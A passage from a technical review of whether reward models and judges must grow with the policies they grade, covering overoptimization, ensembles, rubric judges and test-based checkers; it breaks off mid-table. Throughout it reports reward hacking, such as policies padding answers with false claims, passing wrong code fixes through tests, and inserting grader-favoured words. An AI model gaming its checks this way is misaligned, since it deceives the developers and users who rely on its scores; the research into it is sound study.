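Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to collapse early. The researchers delayed the collapse by averaging the training loss differently and by squeezing rewards into the range −1 to 1, so that extreme scores counted for less. These changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The last 400 steps raised the ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-controlled score from 46.6 to 45.8. The differences are small, but they suggest that the extra training mostly improved style.

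A different policy of 8 billion parameters, trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, did about as well without these measures. The researchers used that reward model for the versions they released. Because the policies differed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of reward model size on stability.

RewardBench scores did not reliably predict which reward model would train the best policy. Reward models with low scores usually led to poor policies, but the researchers found that differences between scores above about 90 were of little use for predicting policy quality. They considered a reward model's weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers, more important.

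### Smaller gains on a mixture of tasks

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found a smaller benefit. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. About 40% of the data was general chat, and the rest was maths and code. Each reward model handled all of it, learning from human preferences on the chat data and from right-or-wrong labels on the maths and code.

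These are the results for PPO when the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 48.2 | 52.8 | 53.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.3 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.1 | 69.4 |
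| Average | 50.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Reinforcement learning with the smaller reward model added 2.3 points on average, and the larger reward model added another 0.6. The larger one helped on all four reasoning benchmarks and hurt on MMLU. On AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggested that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

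This seems to contradict the Nemotron result, but the studies differ in several ways. Hou and colleagues compared reward models whose sizes differed 3.6-fold, not tenfold. Most of their data concerned tasks with correct answers, and the reasoning gains probably came more from recognizing correct solutions than from understanding what people like. They also did not correct AlignBench scores for style, so the smaller reward model may have done better partly by encouraging length or formatting.

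The training algorithm may also have hidden some of the benefit of a larger reward model. Both reward models improved answers much more through best-of-n sampling than through reinforcement learning. A larger reward model can recognize better answers without the policy learning to write them.

*WorldPM* may reconcile the two studies. It reports on preference models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, trained on 15 million comparisons from public forums. The models' ability to spot deceptive features in answers improved consistently with size, but their agreement with the subjective preferences of small groups did not. A larger reward model may thus be better at ignoring superficial features, such as length, without being better at predicting a particular group's taste.

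Size is a poor guide to how well reward models from different developers resist exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs in which one answer was good and the other tried to exploit the grader. The models chose the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time. On most kinds of exploit, the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion parameters. The models also differed in training data and design, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

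A wider sweep used labels from GPT-4 instead of people. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with reward models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Policies trained with the smaller reward models improved faster at first but levelled off at lower scores. In the paper's main set-up, each reward model was a frozen language model with a single trainable layer on top, so the advantage of the larger ones probably came from what they had learned in pretraining.

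### Larger and better policies

All of these comparisons kept the policy's size fixed while the reward model grew. They show that a 7-billion-parameter policy can benefit from a 72-billion-parameter reward model, but they don't show that a 70-billion-parameter policy would need one with 700 billion.

Hou and colleagues varied the policy's size from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from reinforcement learning on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. With a 200-billion-parameter reward model, the gain also shrank as policies grew. Hou and colleagues thought inaccurate rewards might be part of the cause.

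As in the 2022 experiments, the larger policies may have had less room to improve. Hou and colleagues do not discuss whether the advantage of the 200-billion-parameter reward model over the 32-billion one grew with policy size. Such growth would suggest that larger policies need larger reward models.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open model trained partly on human preferences, gives another reason why gains might shrink. The researchers assumed that reward rises faster when a policy's answers to the same prompt receive more varied scores. Across 318 training runs, predictions based on this assumption and on measurements made before training correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. If a larger policy's answers are all about equally good, it should gain less, whatever the size of its grader.

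A reward model smaller than the policy can still produce substantial gains. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters to recognize whether two answers came from the same language model, then fine-tuned them on human rankings. During reinforcement learning, the reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer.

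| Policy | Average score before | Average score after | Share of the remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.36% | 56.33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64.49% | 70.47% | 17% |

The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks. The larger policy gained fewer points but removed the same share of its errors, although it was at least 4.6 times the size of its reward model. But this compares only two policies, from different families. The reference answers also made grading easier, because the reward model could grade against them without inferring what a good answer would contain.

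A policy's answers become harder to grade as they improve, even when the policy's size stays the same. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time when the replies came from their early models, 70% when an earlier reward model had selected the replies, and 67% when the replies came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier argument about noise.

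What people want may change too. Every two weeks, Reflection AI collected new human ratings of answers from its latest models. When the models were weak, raters cared most about whether an answer covered everything in the request. As the models improved, raters cared less about coverage and more about focus. A reward model of any size fitted to the early ratings would keep rewarding additional material after users had begun to prefer shorter answers.

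In Reflection AI's first training recipe, the policy's rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. After the researchers switched to stronger judges and gave the policy better answers to compete against, the rating levelled off early instead. It rose throughout training only after they also fixed several exploits. The company's automatic judge predicted that people would prefer the finished model's answers to those of a competitor, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred them 56.3% of the time. The researchers changed several things between recipes, so the improvement cannot be credited to stronger judges alone.

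## Strong policies against fixed rules, rubrics and language-model judges

When the grader is a formula, a test suite or a checklist that a language model applies, researchers can keep it fixed and strengthen only the policy. This directly tests whether stronger policies exploit a given grader more.

### Larger networks and a fixed reward formula

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran this test on small neural networks that control simulations and write no text. The four simulations covered road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. The researchers defined the true rewards and nine slightly wrong proxies. They trained networks on the proxies, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, and scored the results with the true rewards.

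In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those the fall was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the network controls cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merge their cars, which slows the others a little. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp permanently. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If the car never joins, 19 cars travel at 30 and one stands still, so the average is 28.5. The proxy is higher in the second case, even though one car never finishes its journey.

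The effect of larger networks depended on the kind of flaw in the proxy. Four of the proxies included the right quantities with the wrong weights, and larger networks lowered the true reward in only one of those cases. The other five left a quantity out, replaced it with a related one or measured it on only part of the road, and larger networks lowered the true reward in four of them. Replacing average speed with average journey time would have removed the traffic problem at every network size without making the formula longer, so the grader had to be more complete for a stronger policy but did not have to be larger.

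Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in all but one of the settings where they measured them, even for the trained networks, so a positive correlation did not rule out exploitation. Policies could also become stronger without extra parameters. With the network's size fixed, giving the policy finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

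The sudden drops resemble the break in smooth trends that Gao and colleagues warned might come with more capable models. But these networks learned from scratch, so the smallest may have been too weak to discover the trick. Language-model policies start far more competent, and developers usually compare a much narrower range of sizes.

### A rubric with a weak judge and a strong one

For open-ended questions, developers often write a rubric for each prompt, with a weight for every criterion, and have a language model check the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies this way on medical and science questions. The reward for an answer is

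reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric on treating a fever gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for giving the maximum daily dose, and −2 for recommending antibiotics. An answer that does the first, forgets the second and avoids the third earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. (In the study's own rubrics every weight was positive.)

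The researchers trained the main policy, which had 7 billion parameters, against two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, in separate runs. They chose these judges by comparing several candidates with the majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with this panel on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

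A judge's size did not reliably predict how often it agreed with the panel. GPT-OSS-20B, a sixth the size of the strong judge, agreed with the panel on 90% of medical criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger than GPT-OSS-20B but agreed on only 62%, mostly because it accepted criteria that the panel rejected.

To separate improvement from exploitation, the researchers examined each policy's answers to the same 300 prompts every 25 training steps. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous check. The credit is incorrect if all three panel members say that the answer does not meet the criterion. Then

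exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

If the new credits are worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects credits worth 10 of them, the rate is 25%. The measure is conservative because one lenient panel member is enough to keep a credit from being counted as rejected.

| Domain | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
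|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The weak judge's score rose sharply in both domains while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain to the end.

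The weak judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of this. On the untrained policy's medical answers, only 10% of its verdicts were wrong acceptances, yet 39% of the first new credits during training were wrong. The 10% figure probably includes many criteria that an answer clearly meets or misses, while training mostly changes the borderline ones.

The most useful evidence on policy size comes from two runs that repeated the medical experiment with the same weak judge but replaced the 7-billion-parameter policy with policies of 14 and 32 billion. In all three runs the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so by this measure the largest policy, 4.6 times the size of the original, exploited the judge no more than the original did. The three policies also ended with similar scores from the weak judge, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel, which made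 the gap between proxy and reference reward smaller for them. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion policy, step 200 for the 14-billion policy, and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the 32-billion policy. These results don't suggest that the larger policies made the judge ineffective sooner.

That agrees with the 2022 comparison of two policies by Gao and colleagues and has a similar weakness, since it covers a narrow range of sizes with a single run of each. It fits less well with the short-story experiments, where larger policies peaked in fewer steps against the same reasoning judge. The drops that Pan and colleagues saw came from networks that differed in size by far larger factors.

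Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Of the 53,447 incorrect credits the researchers sorted, 36% went to answers that met only some parts of a criterion with several parts, 35% to answers that only implied what the judge credited, and 29% to answers that matched the general topic but not the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. Training against either judge produced more of these errors but no new kinds, which may be why a larger policy gained no special advantage.

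The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers were when the policy could not see it. In all four main runs, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the weak judge's score rose almost to the end.

### What a better judge did not fix

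Even the strong judge can only check what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and training improved only one of the four that the researchers reported alongside overall quality:

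| Quality | Change after training with the strong judge |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it might mislead, so the policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. A stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality to less than half of what it was with the weak judge in medicine, and to about a fifth in science.

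A larger judge applies a flawed rubric more faithfully. Developers can add criteria or revise the rubric during training, but this is different from enlarging the grader. The comparison also depends on a panel of language models. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel members and the strong judge did about equally well. GPT-4o-mini was only 4 to 7 points behind on a measure of agreement with the experts, although it had held up far worse in training.

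### Judges that predict test results

Programming lets researchers compare a judge with an exact checker on the same task. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on short Python problems with three tests each. In the baseline runs, a program executed the tests and the reward was the fraction that passed. In two other runs, a language model read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. All the scores below come from executed tests on 90 held-out problems, where the untrained policy scored 0.487.

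| Grader during training | Size ratio | Best score | Final score | Share of the baseline's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | – | 0.900 | 0.884 | 100% |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 3.75 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 93% |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.652 | 53% |

Training against a judge half the size of the policy still produced about half of the possible gain. The true score peaked around step 39, then fell while the judge's score rose. Gupta and Joshi (2026) classify the run as a plateau in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in this kind of training, but the original figures look more like mild overoptimization.

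Each judge had only one training run, and the two judges differed in more than size. Both accepted over 90% of the test results that really were passes, but the smaller one also accepted more failures. The larger judge is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does no more computation per token than the 4-billion judge. A grader can therefore have many more parameters without using a larger share of compute. The larger judge also has the same name as the one that agreed with the medical panel on only 62% of criteria, so a grader that is nearly good enough for short programs can be far too inaccurate for medical rubrics.

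Plesner and colleagues also added random errors to the executed tests. They used a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the policy write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one condition, they inverted every result in a group with probability p, so that passes became failures and the reverse. Inverting a group exactly reverses the direction in which training pushes the policy, so on average the push is

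(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

times its normal strength. At p = 0.2 it keeps 60% of its strength and still points the right way. The average of two late scores was within 1 point of the baseline at every error rate up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. The policy did clearly worse at 40%. The formula ignores a small penalty for badly formatted answers, which the researchers left uncorrupted, and the intervals around these averages are wide enough to hide losses of a few points.

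Errors spread over individual answers did more harm. Inverting the reward for 10% of answers separately lowered the best score by about 4 points, because it scrambled the ranking within each group. Still, training with the 4-billion-parameter judge went far worse than any of these runs with 10% errors. The judge's mistakes depended on what the policy wrote, so training could steer the policy towards answers that the judge misjudged.

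### Which errors a stronger policy exploits

Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion across their 58 studies. If a grader wrongly accepts a fraction a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of good ones, and the errors are otherwise random, the training signal shrinks to 1 − a − b of its original size. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, 70% of the signal remains, which mostly just slows training. Errors are much more dangerous when they follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce.

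In one arithmetic experiment they describe, a grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and task accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under normal training. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked the advantage a trigger gave, multiplied by how often the policy used it before training. This fits the earlier argument that the danger depends on how often the starting policy gives an overrated answer, not on the policy's size as such. Gupta and Joshi also cite an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that resisted exploiting a flawed test harness even after training on examples of it, while Qwen policies of similar size learned to do so.

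*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of different errors against an exact standard. It uses software rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the login level. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features caused any decision. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to explain decisions by naming the features responsible. The true reward is high when the policy names the features that mattered and no others.

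The researchers then broke the grader in several ways and trained the policy against each version. The policy's true score on held-out rules was 0.731 before this training.

| Grader | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| Exact, with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
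| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| No penalty for naming extra features | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The last two graders give too much credit to padded answers. The policy learned to name eight features where three would do, and in one run the final grader gave a score of 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. With the grader that checked only the decision, the policy almost always got the decision right, so every answer in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The grader with a missing rule gave many wrong scores but usually ranked answers in the right order, which is most of what GRPO needs.

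Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes before training by writing test answers of known quality and counting how often each grader preferred the worse of two. For the same amount of misranking, graders that scored answers too high did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored them too low. Over-generous graders also did more harm in repeat runs with other software and another model, but the damage varied widely and was often much smaller.

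One of those repeats tested a stronger policy. A Phi model that started with a true score of 0.672 and trained with the grader that ignores padding ended only 0.017 below one trained with the exact grader. When more preliminary training raised the same model's starting score to 0.764, the gap grew to 0.087. The more competent policy exploited a flaw that the weaker one had barely exploited. This is a single comparison and the first gap was within the noise, but nothing else had changed. The extra competence came from training, not size, and no policy in the study had more than 4 billion parameters.

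Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a policy first finds a flaw. They used a 27-billion-parameter judge and added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a rigid format. A 4-billion-parameter policy began exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 steps in six of the eight settings and never did in the other two. It found a bonus sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature.

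How quickly the habit then spread seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, blessings and self-praise but only 66% of the time for the format, and exploitation of the format bonus spread much more slowly. A larger policy would presumably manage the format more easily and exploit that bonus faster, but the researchers worked mainly with one policy and did not test this.

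### Graders weaker than the policy

If graders had to match their policies, a weak grader should be nearly useless to a strong policy. The oldest relevant experiment is in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which used language models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A generator model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a verifier model learned to predict which were correct. At test time, the verifier chose among many new solutions. Enlarging only the generator raised accuracy more than enlarging only the verifier, though larger verifiers needed fewer training problems to become useful.

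*TinyGSM* (2023) points the other way. It tested generators and verifiers of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the same kind of school maths, and concludes that when the total number of parameters is fixed, it may be better to enlarge the verifier than the generator. This surprised the researchers, who had expected checking to be easier than solving. The best pairing depends on the task and on how good the generator already is. In both studies the verifier only selected among finished solutions, and the generator never trained against it, so neither shows how much a generator could exploit a smaller verifier.

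A strong grader can also make up for a weak generator. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote 64 solutions to each of 181 maths problems and GPT-4o checked them. Together they solved as many problems as GPT-4o did alone, and GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem instead of 483. The 193 tokens almost certainly don't include reading the 64 solutions, and they leave out the small model's work, so the reduction in total computation is smaller than these figures suggest, and there may be none.

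In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4-class model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, provided the training encouraged it to keep its own confident answers when they disagreed with the labels. It did much worse at predicting which chat answer people would prefer, where ordinary training closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train a large reward model on a small model's judgements.

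The labels in that work were also fixed in advance, so the student could not search for answers that the weak model would overrate, as a policy does in reinforcement learning. Weak graders get worse as the answers improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. This is some of the clearest evidence that stronger policies need better graders, although it comes from a test on finished answers, not a training run.

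### Checkers that run tests or compare answers

An answer key or a test suite has no parameters, and running a hundred tests on a program takes about the same compute whether a small policy or a large one wrote it. The grader's size relative to the policy and its share of compute can therefore both shrink towards zero as policies grow. For tasks with such a checker, the grader doesn't need to get larger, but it is harder to determine how much of what developers want the checker covers.

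Some of the gaps only waste effort. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers mathematically identical to the correct one but written differently. Policies lose reward for correct answers that the checker rejects, and may learn to write answers in the format it expects.

Other gaps let bad work earn reward. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests, a model looking for loopholes found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. We would expect a stronger policy or a longer training run to find more holes in the same tests too. On a set of logic puzzles, the task was to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only whether each example had the right label. Trained policies listed the labels instead, in one case on up to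 74% of the hard puzzles. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the person meant.

A gap leads to trouble only if the policy can find and reproduce it. The original tests for the short Python problems above let through a fair number of wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on these tests raised the reward by about 8 points with no real change in accuracy on new problems, and the wrong programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

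Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such a gap makes a policy worse. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the fraction of answers that the checker accepts and q the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. The policy's true accuracy is then p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The reward has improved, but accuracy has fallen from 0.45 to 0.42. In general, accuracy falls whenever

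p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

so that the shift towards wrong answers outweighs the gain in acceptance. Wrong answers also contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of the accepted ones, so a higher q tends to push itself higher still. That tendency can fail if the changes that make accepted answers more likely happen to favour the correct ones.

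Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect the problem from the record of a training run. Every accepted answer might be correct, or some might be wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in either case, so the policy learns the same things and every score, probability and gradient in the logs is identical. Collecting more results from the same checker does not help distinguish the two cases.

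The solution is to audit some accepted answers using a method that reliably determines whether they are correct. In an experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while accuracy fell, and a correction based on audits of only some of the answers reversed the decline. When a program already passes all its tests, an audit usually means that a person or a capable model reads the code, so the question of how large the grader must be still applies to whatever the tests don't cover.

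## Making a grader more robust without enlarging it

Besides adding parameters, developers can make a grader harder to exploit by combining several graders, collecting new labels as the policy changes, or rewriting the criteria that a judge applies. If these measures work as well as extra parameters, graders need not grow in step with policies, even where stronger policies need better grading. Each measure has drawbacks, though, and some may get worse as the policy grows.

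### Scoring with several reward models

A set of reward models that score the same answer is called an ensemble. Coste and colleagues built theirs from five copies of one pretrained model. All five learned from the same data, and only the random seed differed, which changed the initial scalar head and the order of the examples. The researchers tried taking the average of the five scores, taking the lowest (worst-case optimization), and subtracting a penalty for disagreement (uncertainty-weighted optimization):

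reward = mean − λ × variance

where λ is a number the developers choose.

Suppose the five models score answer A at 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 4.8, and answer B at 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5. The fifth model has badly overrated A.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 0.67 | 1.50 |

The average still favours A, so training would reinforce whatever fooled the fifth model. Both of the other rules favour B.

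With best-of-n and members of 44 million parameters, all three rules raised the final gold reward above that of a typical single member, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging still led to it with the noisy labels. Under PPO, the cautious rules only reduced the decline. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept gold reward considerably lower.

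Ensembles helped at every reward model size the researchers tried, including 1.3 billion parameters, close to the policy's 1.4 billion. Their benefit adds to that of size, so size still matters. Fine-tuning five copies avoids pretraining a larger model, but scoring an answer with all five takes as much computation as scoring it with one model five times larger. The fair comparison for five 44-million-parameter members is therefore a single 220-million-parameter reward model, which the researchers did not train.

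Ensembles looked less effective when the labels came from people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed once the researchers optimized against them. Those from different pretraining runs disagreed most.

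An ensemble whose members differ in pretraining should therefore catch more errors. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with such an ensemble of 3-billion-parameter members produced answers that a larger reward model scored above the starting policy's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining, as Coste's did, and 85.3% for a typical single model. Under reinforcement learning with the more diverse ensembles, the larger reward model's scores fell only when the members had 220 million parameters, so size still mattered. A separate judge without access to the preference data detected more exploitation.

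Some exploits survived in every ensemble because all the members rewarded them. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in one set of preference data, but roughly half of the policy's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* supplies a proof of why averaging helps: *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a policy's gains carry over to gold reward when the proxy is close to it, and that averaging brings the proxy closer. How much closer depends on how far the members share their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges. If J judges have equally large errors, and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is ρ, then

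effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and twenty to 1.9, and no number of them would reach 2. In the earlier example about noise, a stronger policy required a grader with a quarter of the original error variance. Four independent judges would achieve that, but it would take sixteen with a correlation of 0.2, and no ensemble could do it with a correlation of 0.25 or more.

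Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can distinguish the two cases using only the judges' scores, much as Moya and colleagues proved for a single checker. Distinguishing them requires some outside measure of quality.

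Choosing judges from different developers may lower the correlation, but it doesn't guarantee safety. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy rewarded with the average verdict of four models from different families, including the policy itself. Its accuracy on school maths improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment used only averaging, which was also the weakest combining rule in Coste's experiments with noisy labels.

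*UMM-RM* (2025) lists several ways to reduce the computation an ensemble needs for scoring, including sharing everything except the models' output layers and averaging the members' parameters into one model. But the members usually share their pretraining too, which Eisenstein and colleagues found made ensembles less diverse. A full ensemble therefore gains robustness through more computation at inference rather than a larger grader, and the errors its members share limit that gain.

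### Training again on fresh labels

Developers can also stop partway, collect preferences on the current policy's answers, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round gains

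(d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k))

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the k rounds together gain

d × (α − β × log d) + β × d × log k

The first part is the gain from a single run over the same distance, so fresh labels contribute β × d × log k.

With the invented values from earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run reaches its peak gain of 1.36 at a distance of 2.72. Four rounds add 0.5 × 2.72 × log 4, or about 1.9, at that distance, for a total of 3.2. Using k rounds also moves the peak k times further out. Two rounds would shift it from 7.4 nats to about 30, while in the earlier example, doubling the nats at the peak took a reward model about 30 times larger.

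These figures are probably too optimistic. With four rounds, each covers a distance of only 0.68, or 0.46 nats, and the formula is unreliable over such short distances. It also implies that adding rounds would bring unlimited gains, but Gao and colleagues expected the result to hold only up to some maximum k.

The added term also contains no α, so repeated training does not change the loss from noise in the scores, which α reflects. Repeated training helps with answers outside the training range, because new labels bring the policy's current answers back inside that range.

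In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million and 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds they collected new preferences for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains in gold reward tapered off after the third. Every design still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round.

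Pooling the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. It also means each reward model takes more compute to train than the last. If the first takes one unit of compute, the fourth takes four, and all four together take ten.

The researchers also found that restarting each round from the original policy was robust, while policies continued from the latest one often failed to recover from exploitation learned early on. Gao's assumption that distances add up across rounds describes a policy that continues. A policy that restarts has to cover the whole distance again against the new reward model, so the formula doesn't describe the safer method.

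Repeated training therefore lets a grader of fixed size supervise more optimization, but it requires more labels and extra training runs. The number of labels could become very large, because the theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the comparisons needed grow exponentially with KL divergence.

Some methods adapt the reward model without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits it to the current policy using the original data, and reports a higher final reward than ordinary PPO, which levelled off early. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also gives the reward model the policy's internal activations. The researchers had found a reward model that favoured apologies, and noticed that the policy's activations distinguished exploitative answers from normal ones. Both methods use computation in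 place of labelling, but neither can add information about human preferences that the original labels lack.

### Judges that learn alongside the policy

A policy learns little when the grader gives all of the policy's answers the same score. Such ties become more likely as the answers improve and grow more alike. Moving 1% of the policy's probability from an answer that scores 0.6 to one that scores 0.8 raises the average reward by 0.002. If both answers score 0.8, the average reward doesn't change.

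*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, describes a grader that adapts to the policy. One model, the generator, reads the prompt and eight of the policy's answers, then writes weighted yes-or-no criteria. A second model, the verifier, checks every answer against them. Training alternates between the generator and the policy, while the verifier stays fixed.

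The generator earns more reward for criteria that separate the answers. If a fraction p of the answers meets a criterion, that criterion contributes p × (1 − p), which is 0 when every answer passes and 0.25 when half do. This alone would also reward irrelevant criteria, or criteria that favour the worse answers. The researchers therefore apply the same criteria to sets of seven answers already ranked by quality and reward the generator for reproducing the ranking, so the method still needs preference data.

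The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter policy, scored by a separate language model. GPU hours are relative to training with no reward model.

| Grader | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard 2.0 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 38.5 | 9.0 | – |
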